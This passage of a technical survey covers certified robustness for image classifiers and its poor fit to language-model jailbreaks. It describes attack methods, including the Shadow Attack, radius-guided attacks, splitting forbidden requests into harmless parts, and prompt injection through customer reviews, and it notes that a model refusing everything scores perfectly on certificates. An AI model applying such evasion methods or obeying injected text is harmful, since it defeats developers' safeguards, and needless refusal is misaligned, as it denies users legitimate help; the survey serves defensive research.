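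Running the network in bfloat16 would add further error. When Murray ran the dense test networks in float16, a more precise 16-bit format, false certificates appeared at radii from about 0.0004 to 0.009. Rounding errors in bfloat16 are eight times as large. If the radii grew in proportion, they would reach about 0.07, half the smallest benchmark radius of 36/255. This is a rough extrapolation to a very different network, and hardware that adds up products in higher precision would reduce the error.

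The design alone therefore doesn't make the bound exact, but a certifier could repair it by applying Gram iteration in double precision to the stored weights and using the resulting constant in place of 1. Accounting for rounding when the network runs would also require extending Murray's theory to LipNeXt's final pooling step.

### A million certificates

Better code and careful arithmetic can remove all of these errors, but not the failure probability stated in advance for randomized smoothing, which comes from estimating a vote with a finite sample. Lowering that probability doesn't protect against bugs or rounding errors, because the calculation assumes there are none.

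CERTIFY is usually run with a failure probability of up to 0.1% per run, so a million runs can produce up to 1,000 false certificates on average. A certificate is false if CERTIFY overestimates the vote share and states a larger radius than the true share justifies, whether or not an adversarial example lies within that radius. The 0.1% applies to every run, including those in which CERTIFY abstains, so the error rate among the certificates it issues can be higher. If it abstains half the time, issuing a million certificates takes two million runs, and up to 2,000 of those certificates can be false on average.

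If each run independently fails with the full 0.1% probability, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 runs is 63%. The same chance applies to a developer who certifies one image 1,000 times with new noise and reports only the largest radius. Setting each run's failure probability to one in a billion keeps the chance of any false certificate in a million runs below 0.1%, and usually reduces the radius very little.

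Reusing noise samples across inputs, as in Voráček and Hein's fast version, doesn't change the average number of failures, but the failures are no longer independent, so one unlucky set of samples could void many certificates at once. The declared 0.1% failure probability also assumes that the input is chosen independently of the noise. An attacker who learned the reused samples could search for inputs on which they give a misleading vote, and the 0.1% would no longer apply to those inputs.

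## Attacks outside the certified ball and the dispute over what certificates are worth

Even a certificate free of coding and rounding errors can accompany a wrong answer. An attacker can move an image out of the certified ball, change its true class without leaving the ball, or alter it in a way that no small ball would cover. These attacks do not contradict the proofs, but researchers disagree about how much security the proofs provide in light of them.

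### Certified wrong answers

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, designed an attack that makes a classifier mislabel an image and certify the wrong label. Most attacks fix a maximum distance and search within it. Their Shadow Attack has no such limit. It looks for a change δ that minimises

$$L(x+\delta,\, \bar{y}) + \lambda_c\, C(\delta) + \lambda_{tv}\, TV(\delta) + \lambda_s\, D(\delta).$$

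L is the loss for a chosen wrong class ȳ, and the λs are fixed weights. The other terms keep the change inconspicuous. C penalises a large average change in any colour channel, TV penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, and D penalises changes that differ between red, green and blue. Smoothly lightening or darkening large areas keeps these penalties small, but the change can have a large l2 norm because it affects so many pixels.

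Against randomized smoothing, the attack averages L over 400 noisy copies of the image, since a large certified radius requires nearly all the copies to get the same wrong label. It tries every wrong class and keeps the best result, though on ImageNet it tries only ten classes to save computation. It found an adversarial example for every image on which the classifier didn't abstain. The table gives the average certified radii.

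| Dataset | σ | Unaltered images | Attack images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the mislabelled attack images had larger certified radii than the originals at every noise level. Training the base classifier with SmoothAdv didn't prevent this. The resulting average radii at σ = 0.50 were 0.60 for unaltered images and 0.65 for attack images.

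The certificates on the attack images are valid. Suppose a photograph has a certified radius of 0.47 for "cat" and its altered version has a certified radius of 0.65 for "dog". Certified balls with different labels can't overlap, so the two images are at least 1.12 apart. A change of that size, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, shifts each color value by only about 5 brightness levels, so an attacker can leave the certified ball without making a conspicuous change.

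The attack also works on networks trained with CROWN-IBP, which are certified against l-infinity perturbations. The certifier starts from the range each pixel may take and computes, layer by layer, the range each unit can take. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, the eight larger networks correctly labelled and certified 46% of unaltered images on average, and they mislabelled and certified 50% of attack images. (The paper's text puts the second figure at roughly 15%, but its table contradicts this.) At 8/255, the figures were 29% and 33%.

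On ImageNet with σ of 0.50 or more, a system that required a large certified radius would probably have rejected more attack images than ordinary ones, but that advantage may not last. In *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defenses with Ghost Certificates*, Vo, Haq and colleagues (2026) concentrate the change in selected regions of the photograph. They report imperceptible changes that give ImageNet photographs a wrong label with a larger certified radius than the original class had, even against DensePure, a smoothing defence that uses a diffusion model.

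### Changes of class inside the ball

A classifier should give the same answer throughout the ball only if every image in it deserves the same label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested whether this condition holds on MNIST. For each of 100 test digits, a program slightly rotated and shifted images of other digits, picked the closest match, and altered the original towards it within an l-infinity budget. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people then labelled a mix of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

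With a budget of 0.3, the program succeeded on 21% of the digits and the researcher on 26%. With a budget of 0.4, the rates were 37% and 88%. Tramèr and colleagues then tested a CROWN-IBP network with a certified accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4. On the program's 100 images for that radius, the network gave the original label for 96% but matched the human labels for only 63%. On the handmade images, it matched them for 12%. The certified accuracy of 87% is valid, but it doesn't guarantee 87% accuracy under attack, because a perturbation within the radius can change the correct label.

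An undefended network did better on these images. When alterations within a budget of 0.3 changed the label people gave, the undefended network's label matched theirs 33% of the time, while the label from a network adversarially trained for that budget never did. The sample is small, but the pattern held for every robust model the researchers tested. They suggest that such models rely on features that predict the label in the data set and are hard to alter, but don't define the class. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training set made robust models match people's labels more often, though models trained for large budgets still did worse than the undefended one.

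These results weaken the argument from separated classes. In MNIST, the closest training images with different labels are 0.737 apart in l-infinity, so balls of radius 0.3 around them don't overlap. But people saw a different digit in a fifth of the images that the program had altered by 0.3. The distances between images in a data set don't measure how close an image is to pictures of another class that aren't in the set.

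For photographs, certified radii are still mostly too small to include images whose correct label has changed. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in an ImageNet photograph by a change of l2 norm 19, while the largest radii in the smoothing benchmarks are around 3. Small objects are an exception. Changing every RGB value by 0.3 in an area of 5 by 5 pixels has an l2 norm of only 2.6, and could be enough to alter or hide an object of that size.

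### Rotations, shifts and patches

Some changes that people barely notice are very large in the l2 and l-infinity norms. Suppose the left half of a 224 by 224 pixel picture is black and the right half is white. Shifting it sideways by one pixel changes all 672 color values in one column by their full range, so the l2 distance is about 26 and the l-infinity distance is 1, the maximum. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, found that rotations and shifts fool leading image classifiers, and that adding rotated and shifted images to the training set helps relatively little. They also found that following the gradient, the standard way to search for an attack, doesn't reliably find the worst rotation or shift.

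A patch attack changes a small area of an image as much as the attacker likes. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested smoothed classifiers against two such attacks, simulated on digital images. The first put patterned eyeglass frames, covering 6.5% of the pixels, on photographs of ten people. At all three noise levels from 0.25 to 1, accuracy fell below 20% even under fairly weak attacks, and often to nearly zero under strong ones. The second put stickers on 40 images of stop signs. The best smoothed classifier kept slightly more than 60% accuracy, about 40 points less than without stickers. It still did better than adversarially trained classifiers, which stayed below 50% under the stronger attacks.

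Certificates can cover patches if they are designed to. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple attacks break most earlier patch defences, which try to clean the image before classifying it, and proposed the first certified defence. *CertMask* (2025) is a more recent certified defence that covers parts of the image with masks. These certificates still depend on an assumption about what the attacker may change.

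### Attackers who need not stay close

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real system in which an attacker would have to keep the altered input indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling case. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can evade automatic detection by cropping the picture or adding a border, since viewers will tolerate the change. A spammer can compose an image from scratch, so there is no original to stay close to. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can show its camera anything. Research papers often cite subtly altered stop signs as a threat to self-driving cars, but an attacker could more easily knock the sign over or put a bag over it, and the car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

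Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unmodified images until the classifier gets one wrong. A defence that lowers clean accuracy makes this attack easier. On ImageNet, smoothing with a diffusion denoiser and σ = 0.50 more than doubled the share of photographs that the classifier BEiT failed to label correctly.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with this part and said so in the paper. He argued that how often a model makes errors on ordinary inputs matters less for security than whether an attacker can easily find errors, repeat them and reuse them against other models. In his view, developers should weigh the loss of clean accuracy against how often they expect attacks.

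Suppose an undefended BEiT gets 88.6% of ordinary photographs right but fails under every attack, while the smoothed version gets 74.4% right and still gets 64.4% right under attacks within an l2 radius of 0.5. Smoothing is then worth using if such attacks make up more than about 18% of all inputs. With the lower accuracies that Zargarbashi and colleagues measured for the same combination of networks, the threshold is about 36%. Few systems are likely to face attacks that often. However, one successful attack may do far more harm than one ordinary mistake, which would lower the threshold. Attacks beyond the certified radius would raise it, since the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

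### What a certificate tells the defender

Altered images can get certificates too, so Cullen and colleagues argue in their 2025 position paper that a certificate gives no information about whether someone has attacked the input. They conclude that the only reliable and useful signal is the absence of a certificate.

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) prove a theorem in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that appears to contradict this. They conclude that if a system answers only when it can certify the input at radius ε, no input it answers is an adversarial example.

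The two results differ in what they assume about the attacker. Suppose ε is 0.5 and the system answers "lorry". If the attacker could move the image by at most 0.5, the original lies inside the certified ball and also gets the answer "lorry", so the attack didn't change the answer. If the attacker could move it by 1.2, the original may lie outside the ball and may be a cat. Mangal and colleagues' theorem assumes the first kind of attacker, while Ghiasi and colleagues' images come from the second. It is usually impossible to determine from the finished image alone which kind of attacker was involved. The theorem is useful where something outside the classifier limits the size of the change, for instance if an attacker can add only a weak signal to a sensor's output. Even then, the answer may be wrong because the classifier was already wrong about the original.

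When there is no attacker, certified predictions may still be more likely to be correct. Mangal and colleagues cite work on camera-based control systems that found networks trained for robustness were more accurate on inputs where they were locally robust. The CIFAR-10 results of Ghiasi and colleagues show why a defender shouldn't rely on this correlation against an attacker who tries to exploit it.

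### Published radii as a guide for attackers

An attacker needn't search inside a certified ball, because no image there can change the classifier's answer. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack based on this fact. At each step, the attack computes the certified radius at the current image and moves further than that. Once the answer has changed, the attack uses the altered image's certified radius to move it closer to the original while keeping the answer wrong. For example, if the altered image is 1.4 from the original and has a certified radius of 0.3 for the wrong class, the attacker can move it almost 0.3 back towards the original, to a distance of about 1.1.

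On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the new attack's successful changes had a median size of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for PGD, a standard gradient attack. The success rates were almost equal, at 91% and 92%, and the new attack took a quarter of the time. On ImageNet, the median was 1.14 for the new attack and 2.05 for PGD, but the new attack succeeded on 63% of images and PGD on 82%. Because the medians include only successes, the new attack's failures on harder images may explain part of that difference.

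These results suggest keeping certificates secret, along with the vote shares, because anyone who knows the vote shares and σ can recompute the radii. Secrecy matters only against attackers with limited access. The usual threat model gives the attacker full knowledge of the classifier, which is enough to compute the certificates. The experiments also assumed access to the network's gradients, so they don't show how much publication would help an attacker who lacked the network. Secrecy would also prevent users and auditors from checking the guarantee. Every successful attack ended outside the certified ball of the original image, as the theorem requires.

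### The case for a minimum standard

Mangal and colleagues accept that real attackers aren't confined to norm balls. They argue that norm-ball robustness is still a minimal requirement, because a classifier that changes its answer in response to meaningless noise isn't fit for use where security matters. They add that the methods extend to other changes, such as rotations, for which a researcher can certify a range of angles instead of a range of pixel values.

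The requirement is reasonable as long as the ball contains no real change of class, but meeting it doesn't necessarily make a classifier safer against other attacks. When Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed measuring errors within a norm ball, they intended it as a toy problem whose solution might carry over to harder ones. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the best solutions don't seem to have carried over to other attacks. They tested the best MNIST defence of the time, an adversarially trained network, by changing only background pixels. The digits remained readable, but accuracy fell to zero. Drawing random lines across the digit also caused an error, after a median of six attempts. On digits from Tramèr and colleagues, robustly trained networks did worse than undefended ones.

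Mangal and colleagues reply that nobody can define similarity of meaning formally, so a proof needs some simpler measure. If a second network judged whether two images were similar, an attacker could fool both networks at once. Tramèr and colleagues consider a distance that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. They prove that constructing one is as hard as classification itself, because a program could use it to label any image by its nearest labelled neighbour. Both papers agree that any practical distance is only a rough substitute for similarity of meaning. Mangal and colleagues see this as a reason to use norm balls anyway, while Tramèr and colleagues see it as a reason to doubt that robustness within them can produce robustness in general.

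The second argument for certificates is that they end the cycle of defences and stronger attacks. The evidence supports this within the certified ball. The attacks in this section all leave the guarantee intact, whereas Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had circumvented most of the empirical defences they examined. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) describes planting examples, called canaries, in the training data of a smoothed classifier and of CROWN-IBP networks. No targeted attack on a canary succeeded within a positive certified radius. The certified radii were also smaller at these planted weaknesses. With smoothing, the average radius was 0.061 for canaries and 0.449 for ordinary examples. Attackers can still choose perturbations outside the ball, where the cycle continues.

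Mangal and colleagues also prove that certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy against any attacker confined to the ball, provided that the true class is constant throughout the ball around every natural input. They regard this condition as mild because images of different classes are well separated in standard data sets. The MNIST experiment shows that separation doesn't guarantee the condition, which fails there at a radius of 0.3. The condition is much more plausible for photographs at the radii that current methods certify.

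Finally, they list wider benefits of norm-ball robustness, including better transfer to new tasks, better detection of unfamiliar inputs and explanations that people find easier to interpret. Much of the work they cite for these benefits is on adversarially trained networks, so it gives some reason to train for robustness but less reason to prefer a method with a proof.

Cullen and colleagues concede that even partial protection improves security, but they object that the word "guarantee" may lead users to neglect other precautions, which would turn certification into "security theatre". They support this claim about behaviour with a comparison to privacy guarantees, not a study of people who use certified classifiers. Stating the norm, the radius and the share of inputs covered would address much of the concern.

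### Comparison with memory-safe languages

Software engineers have removed some vulnerabilities by construction. In C, a program that writes an eleventh item into a list with room for ten can overwrite neighbouring memory, and attackers have long used such errors to take control of computers. Memory-safe languages such as Rust and Java prevent this. The compiler rejects some faulty programs, and the running program checks any access that the compiler can't prove safe and stops if it falls outside the list. The guarantee holds for every input, but it doesn't cover code that the programmer has marked as unsafe or faults in the compiler or its supporting software.

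The closest match to memory safety is a Lipschitz-bounded network that abstains whenever its certified radius is below ε. If it answers "cat" for one image, then any image within ε of it also gets "cat" or an abstention. The network's construction guarantees this for every pair of images, including ones nobody has tested. Abstaining resembles a memory-safe program stopping. Both guarantees also depend on trusted software. Tobler and colleagues found a certifier bug that approved tied scores at any radius, which corresponds to a fault in a compiler. Randomized smoothing fits the comparison less well because each of its certificates comes from a new sample and has a small chance of being false.

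The comparison with memory safety fails because of what each guarantee rules out. Writing outside a list is always an error, but giving two nearby images different labels may be correct. Memory safety also applies to every input, so an attacker can't escape it by choosing an unusual one. A certificate covers only the neighbourhood of one image, and the attacker can submit an image from somewhere else, where the network may be consistently wrong. Researchers chose the norm ball largely because they could prove things about it, whereas the forbidden memory accesses follow from what the program is supposed to do.

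A memory-safe program still does its job on ordinary inputs, but the largest LipNeXt network would give a correct answer on only 41.2% of ImageNet photographs if it abstained whenever it couldn't certify a radius of 36/255. A fallback, such as a human reviewer, would have to handle the inputs it rejected, and attackers can exploit that. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) showed that tampering with training can make the certifier reject far more inputs, shifting most of the work to the fallback. Memory-safe programs have a milder version of this problem, since an attacker may be able to make them stop.

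### Evidence of deployment

There is little public evidence that anyone relies on certified classifiers in practice. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues knew of no applied work that used the standard norm-ball rules to secure a real system. In 2023, Mangal and colleagues, who favour certification, wrote that certified defences "are not widely adopted" and that the practical impact of the research was unclear. In 2025, Cullen and colleagues still described certification research projects as at "low levels of technology readiness". None of the three papers names a product or public service that uses certificates to decide whether to trust a prediction.

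Companies rarely publish details of their security measures, so the missing evidence doesn't prove that nobody uses certified defenses. Adoption may be low because smoothing needs many runs of the network for each image, Lipschitz-bounded networks lose accuracy, and developers have to decide what to do with uncertified inputs. Cullen and colleagues add that the field lacks production-quality code and comparisons of cost across methods. They recommend following the example of OpenDP, an open-source project for privacy guarantees whose contributors check both the proofs and the code.

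## Why a norm-ball guarantee does not carry over to language-model misuse

Developers usually train language models to refuse some requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with such a request anyway. Jailbreaks resemble adversarial examples, since in both cases someone chooses an input to make a model misbehave, but certificates offer little protection against jailbreaks. Some of the obstacles are technical, and better architectures may overcome them, but the main ones come from what a certificate guarantees.

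In a harmless example, a shop instructs its online assistant not to discuss a rival, Marlow's. The attacker is a customer who wants to know whether Marlow's sells kettles for less.

### No original to stay close to

A certificate guarantees that every input near a given input x gets the same answer as x, but the shop wants a guarantee that no prompt at all produces a comparison with Marlow's.

For image classifiers, researchers limit the distance between the altered image and the original so that the correct label stays the same. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, point out that replacing a cat with a dog is not an interesting attack, because the correct label changes too. The shop's rule forbids the comparison whatever the customer typed, so it doesn't depend on an original prompt. The customer writes the whole prompt and has no reason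 to keep it similar to any other. Delattre and Cao (2025), in *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks*, note that attacks on prompts need not respect any norm or budget.

A count shows how much a certificate could cover and how much it would miss. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the customer's question has 20. There are 190 ways to choose two positions, and each can take 49,999 other tokens, so the number of prompts that differ in exactly two places is

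$$190 \times 49{,}999^2 \approx 4.75 \times 10^{11}.$$

A certificate for two token substitutions would protect the refusal on all 475 billion such variants of the question, far more than anyone could test, but it would not cover a paraphrase. Suppose the certified question was "Can you tell me whether the kettles at Marlow's are cheaper than the ones you sell?" The customer could instead write "I'm on a tight budget, so where else in town should I look before I buy a kettle?" This changes nearly every token, so it lies far outside the ball.

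Certifying more questions would still leave ways to ask about the rival uncovered. There are about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 tokens. If 10²⁰ of them were intelligible ways to ask about the rival, covering them all would take at least 200 million balls of this size. The number needed would be much higher, because most of the strings in each ball are gibberish.

### Stability also preserves wrong answers

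Suppose the assistant answers the question about the budget by wrongly recommending Marlow's. A certificate for that prompt guarantees only that neighbouring prompts get the same wrong recommendation. The same is true when an image classifier is confidently wrong, but the problem matters more in language-model misuse because the attacker can choose the starting prompt and needs only one that works, however many others the assistant refuses.

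In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) proves that when a system makes a single decision, the probability that an attack succeeds is at most one minus the probability that the decision survives small changes. The theorem assumes that the decision was correct before the attack and that the attacker makes only local changes. If 95% of decisions are stable, attacks can succeed on at most 5% of requests. If the system also gets 10% of the unaltered requests wrong, the limit rises to 15%. For attacks that are not local, Maloyan gives an empirical model but no proof.

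### Distance is a poor measure of meaning

The paraphrase changes nearly every token and keeps the meaning, but a small edit can also change the meaning enough to change the correct response. "Are your kettles cheaper than last year's?" is a question the assistant should answer, and replacing "last year's" with "Marlow's" turns it into one it should refuse. If the ball around the first question includes this change, a certificate that the assistant answers the first also guarantees that it wrongly answers the second. Certified balls for photographs are mostly too small to contain a real change of class, whereas in text a change of one or two tokens can alter which response is correct.

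Measuring distance between embeddings, the vectors a model uses to represent tokens, helps only partly. Words with opposite meanings, such as "cheap" and "expensive", often have similar vectors because they occur in similar sentences. Defining a distance that always reflected whether a request was permissible would require solving the problem that safety training is meant to solve, much as Tramèr and colleagues showed for image classes.

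Sometimes no single prompt has the forbidden meaning. The customer could ask for the shop's own prices in one conversation and typical prices in town in another, then compare them alone. Rando and colleagues cite work showing that people can similarly break harmful requests into harmless-looking questions. A certificate for each prompt does not cover what the answers reveal together.

### No fixed label to hold constant

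An image classifier returns one of a fixed set of labels, so it is clear whether two of its answers are the same. A language model can word an acceptable reply in many ways, and a reply that begins with a refusal may still go on to give what the user asked for. A guarantee that the text stays identical would be too strict, and a guarantee that it stays harmless needs a definition of harm. Rando and colleagues observe that researchers usually leave this judgement to a second language model. Such judges make mistakes, attackers may be able to fool them, and some count any reply other than a refusal as a successful attack.

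A single prompt can produce many replies, because most systems choose each token at random according to the model's probabilities. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) builds a tree of likely continuations for a prompt, labels each as harmful or safe, and adds up the probability of the harmful ones. In its illustration, always choosing the most probable token produces no harmful reply, but the harmful branches have a total probability of 0.28. A certificate that the most probable reply is stable would not cover those branches.

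A bound on how much the probabilities can change would be more useful, but it weakens over a long reply. Suppose a small change to the prompt can shift at most 1% of the probability at each token, as long as the reply so far is the same. Over 100 tokens, the chance that the original and changed prompts produce identical replies could fall to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Once the replies differ, the model is continuing from different text and the bound no longer applies. The problem is worse for an assistant that takes actions, such as looking up pages and issuing refunds, because each action changes what it reads next.

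### Why attention has no finite Lipschitz constant

Even with a suitable original, distance and label, a Lipschitz certificate would require a bound for the transformer, the architecture that most language models use. Its central component, attention, passes information between tokens. The network computes a score for each pair of tokens from the dot product of their vectors. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and each token's output is the weighted average of the vectors.

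Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that this operation has no finite Lipschitz constant if the inputs can be arbitrarily large. Take three tokens that each consist of one number, 0, s and −s, and let the score of a pair be the product of its numbers. All the scores for the first token are zero, so it weights the three equally and its output is 0. Now change its value from 0 to 0.01. With s = 10, the output rises to 0.67, which is 67 times the change. With s = 100, it rises to 57.5, or 5,750 times the change. In general, the slope at zero is

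$$\frac{1}{N} + a\,\mathrm{Var}(x_1, \dots, x_N),$$

where N is the number of tokens and a depends on the weights. The variance of the tokens has no upper limit, so neither does the slope.

Dot-product self-attention has no global Lipschitz bound because it multiplies the input by itself to get the scores, then uses the resulting weights to average the same input. The softmax function is not the cause, since Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) show in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that its own Lipschitz constant is ½, half the value often given in the literature.

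A real model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so its inputs are bounded. As *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) explains, attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on a bounded region. Kim and colleagues' theorem therefore doesn't rule out certification, but the constant grows with the size of the region. In the example, it is at least 67 if the values can reach 10.

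Kim and colleagues also proposed replacing standard attention with L2 attention, which computes the scores from the squared distance between tokens. With some further restrictions on the weights, it has a finite Lipschitz constant even on unbounded inputs. Their bound in the l2 norm grows roughly with √N·log N, where N is the number of tokens. For 4,096 tokens and attention heads of dimension 64, a common size, the factor that doesn't depend on the weights is about 187. Ten layers with a bound of 187 each would give a product above 10²². Delattre and Cao conclude that existing bounds are vacuous for prompts of thousands of tokens.

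Layer normalization adds to the problem. It subtracts the mean from each token's vector and divides by the standard deviation, which greatly enlarges differences between vectors whose entries are nearly equal. For example, it turns (0.001, −0.001) into (1, −1) and (−0.001, 0.001) into (−1, 1), increasing the distance between them a thousandfold. Implementations usually add a small constant to the variance before dividing. A common value, 0.00001, limits the increase to a factor of at most about 316 per layer, which is still far too large for a useful product bound.

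### Transformers with an enforced bound

Several groups have built transformers with Lipschitz bounds, mostly to make training more stable. *LipsFormer* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) replaces each component of an image transformer that is not Lipschitz continuous. Its attention uses the cosine of the angle between vectors, and its normalization only subtracts the mean. The paper derives an upper bound on the whole network's Lipschitz constant and reports strong accuracy on ImageNet, but the method does not constrain the weights during training, so the bound can become very large.

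Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, constrained the weights throughout training and tested the method on language. They also changed the residual connections. With ordinary ones, even a 1-Lipschitz block can double the bound at every layer. In a network with N layers, they instead used

$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,x + \frac{1}{N}\,\mathrm{block}(x),$$

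which is 1-Lipschitz whenever the block is. They removed layer normalization and scaled the attention scores down further than usual. Attention is then 1-Lipschitz, in the norm they used, as long as its inputs have size at most 1.

The table shows their results for models with 145 million parameters. Accuracy is the share of tokens in unseen internet text that the model predicted correctly.

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy |
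|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | None | 39.4% |
| Weight norms limited to 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| LipsFormer design | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% |
| Weight norms limited to 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| Weight norms limited to 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |

The last model also needed four times as much training text as the ordinary one. With a bound of 10²⁶⁴, the certified radius is effectively zero for any realistic margin.

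The model with a Lipschitz bound of 10 predicts text much less accurately, and its bound is still large for text. Its token vectors have a root-mean-square size of at most 1, so replacing one token can change the input by up to 2 and the output scores by up to 20 in the same norm. Newhouse and colleagues did not compute certificates for prompts.

According to the paper, its bounds may be loose. In one large batch of text, the largest internal value in the model with a bound of 10²⁶⁴ was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer, so the constrained model seems to operate far from the worst case. A tighter calculation might lower the bound considerably, but it would have to lower it by more than 260 orders of magnitude to make it useful. Small bounds are possible on easier tasks. For example, a transformer with two million parameters and a bound below 2 predicted Shakespeare's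 text slightly better than a published baseline, though the baseline may not have been well tuned.

Theory suggests that a Lipschitz bound need not rule out good performance. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, constructed transformers that satisfy a Lipschitz constraint by design. They proved that these can approximate any function in a suitable Lipschitz-constrained class, with guarantees that don't depend on the number of tokens. Like the similar theorem for residual networks, this result doesn't show how to find the weights.

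The certified image models that borrow most from transformers avoid dot-product attention. *LipShiFT* (Menon et al., 2025) improved certified robustness among transformer-based designs with a network that, like LipNeXt, shifts channels between positions. A shift moves information a fixed distance, whereas attention can select a relevant word anywhere in the text, so it is unclear whether this approach would suit language. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer that matches the certified radii of convolutional networks, so they consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to stabilising training than to certification.

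### Noise for discrete tokens

Randomized smoothing works with any architecture, so it avoids the problem with attention. But its standard form adds Gaussian noise, which Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* is not well defined for tokens. For example, adding 0.3 to a token's ID is meaningless. Smoothing can add noise to the embeddings instead, but then most vectors in the certified ball match no token. If the nearest other token is 1.0 away and the certified radius is 0.5, the certificate covers no other prompt.

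The usual substitute for adding noise is to hide tokens at random and take a vote over the model's outputs. Cheng and colleagues keep the application's own template visible and hide only part of the user's text. Suppose an attacker has replaced two of 20 tokens, and each vote uses three tokens chosen at random. The chance that a vote includes neither replacement is (17 × 16)/(20 × 19), or 71.6%. The attack can therefore change at most 28.4% of the votes, so a refusal that had 80% of the votes before the attack keeps its majority.

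To certify two substitutions, the program can show the model at most five of the 20 tokens at a time. With ten tokens visible, the chance that the model sees neither substitution falls to 23.7%, so even a unanimous vote could be overturned. But a model may struggle to tell from five tokens what the customer is asking.

The looser condition that Cheng and colleagues state is wrong. They require the winner's share of the votes to exceed the runner-up's by more than 1 − 2P, where P is the chance that no replaced token is visible. The attack can lower the winner's share by 1 − P and raise the runner-up's by the same amount, so the lead must exceed 2 − 2P. With ten visible tokens and a unanimous vote, their formula certifies two substitutions even though 76% of the votes could change.

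### Certifying a list of forbidden requests

The objections are strongest against a guarantee that covers every prompt, and more limited guarantees avoid some of them. A developer can list requests that the assistant must refuse and treat each one as an original input, which supplies the missing starting point and correct answer. A certificate then covers every permitted edit of a listed request, including edits that nobody has tried, but it doesn't cover paraphrases or requests that the developer didn't think of.

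The problem of meaning becomes less serious because the only errors inside the ball are unnecessary refusals, which make the assistant less useful but not less safe. For example, if changing "Marlow's" to "last year's" makes a forbidden question harmless, the certificate still forces a refusal. However, an assistant that refuses everything would have perfect certificates, so the developer must also measure how many legitimate questions it refuses.

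Rando and colleagues describe norm-ball robustness as a necessary but not sufficient condition for image classifiers, and robustness to bounded edits of listed requests could be a similar condition for language models. They acknowledge that researchers could define such restricted problems and recommend well-defined problems for scientific work. They also discuss the view that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial examples, since a developer only has to suppress certain outputs, not keep the correct label for every image. They answer that a model can express the same harmful information in many ways, so showing that it never does so remains difficult.

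### Certifying a safety filter

Many systems check prompts or replies with a separate filter that labels them safe or unsafe. This filter is a classifier, so it provides the fixed label that open-ended text lacks. Delattre and Cao describe a method called erase-and-check, which runs the filter on a prompt and on versions of it with some tokens removed. If an attacker has added no more tokens than the method can remove, one of these versions is the original harmful prompt. The guarantee is therefore as good as the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful prompts.

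A filter can also use a lower threshold than a majority vote. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, block an input whenever the share of "unsafe" votes exceeds a threshold τ. With Gaussian noise, the certified radius for an unsafe input is

$$r = \sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(\tau)\big),$$

where p_A is now the share of "unsafe" votes. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.841, lowering τ from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the radius from 0.5 to 1.14. The drawback is that the filter then blocks every harmless input that gets more than 10% unsafe votes.

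A filter doesn't remove the other objections. A rewritten request may be far from every prompt the filter recognises, and if the filter wrongly labels it safe, neighbouring requests may pass as well. A filter that checks replies has the same weakness, because the attacker can influence their wording.

### Text hidden in documents

The argument that there is no original is weakest when the attacker isn't the user. Suppose the shop's assistant reads customer reviews before answering, and someone posts a review containing instructions to the assistant. This is a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads. The user's question and the other reviews form a legitimate original. If the website limits each review to 50 words, the attacker controls a known part of the input, much as in a patch attack on an image.

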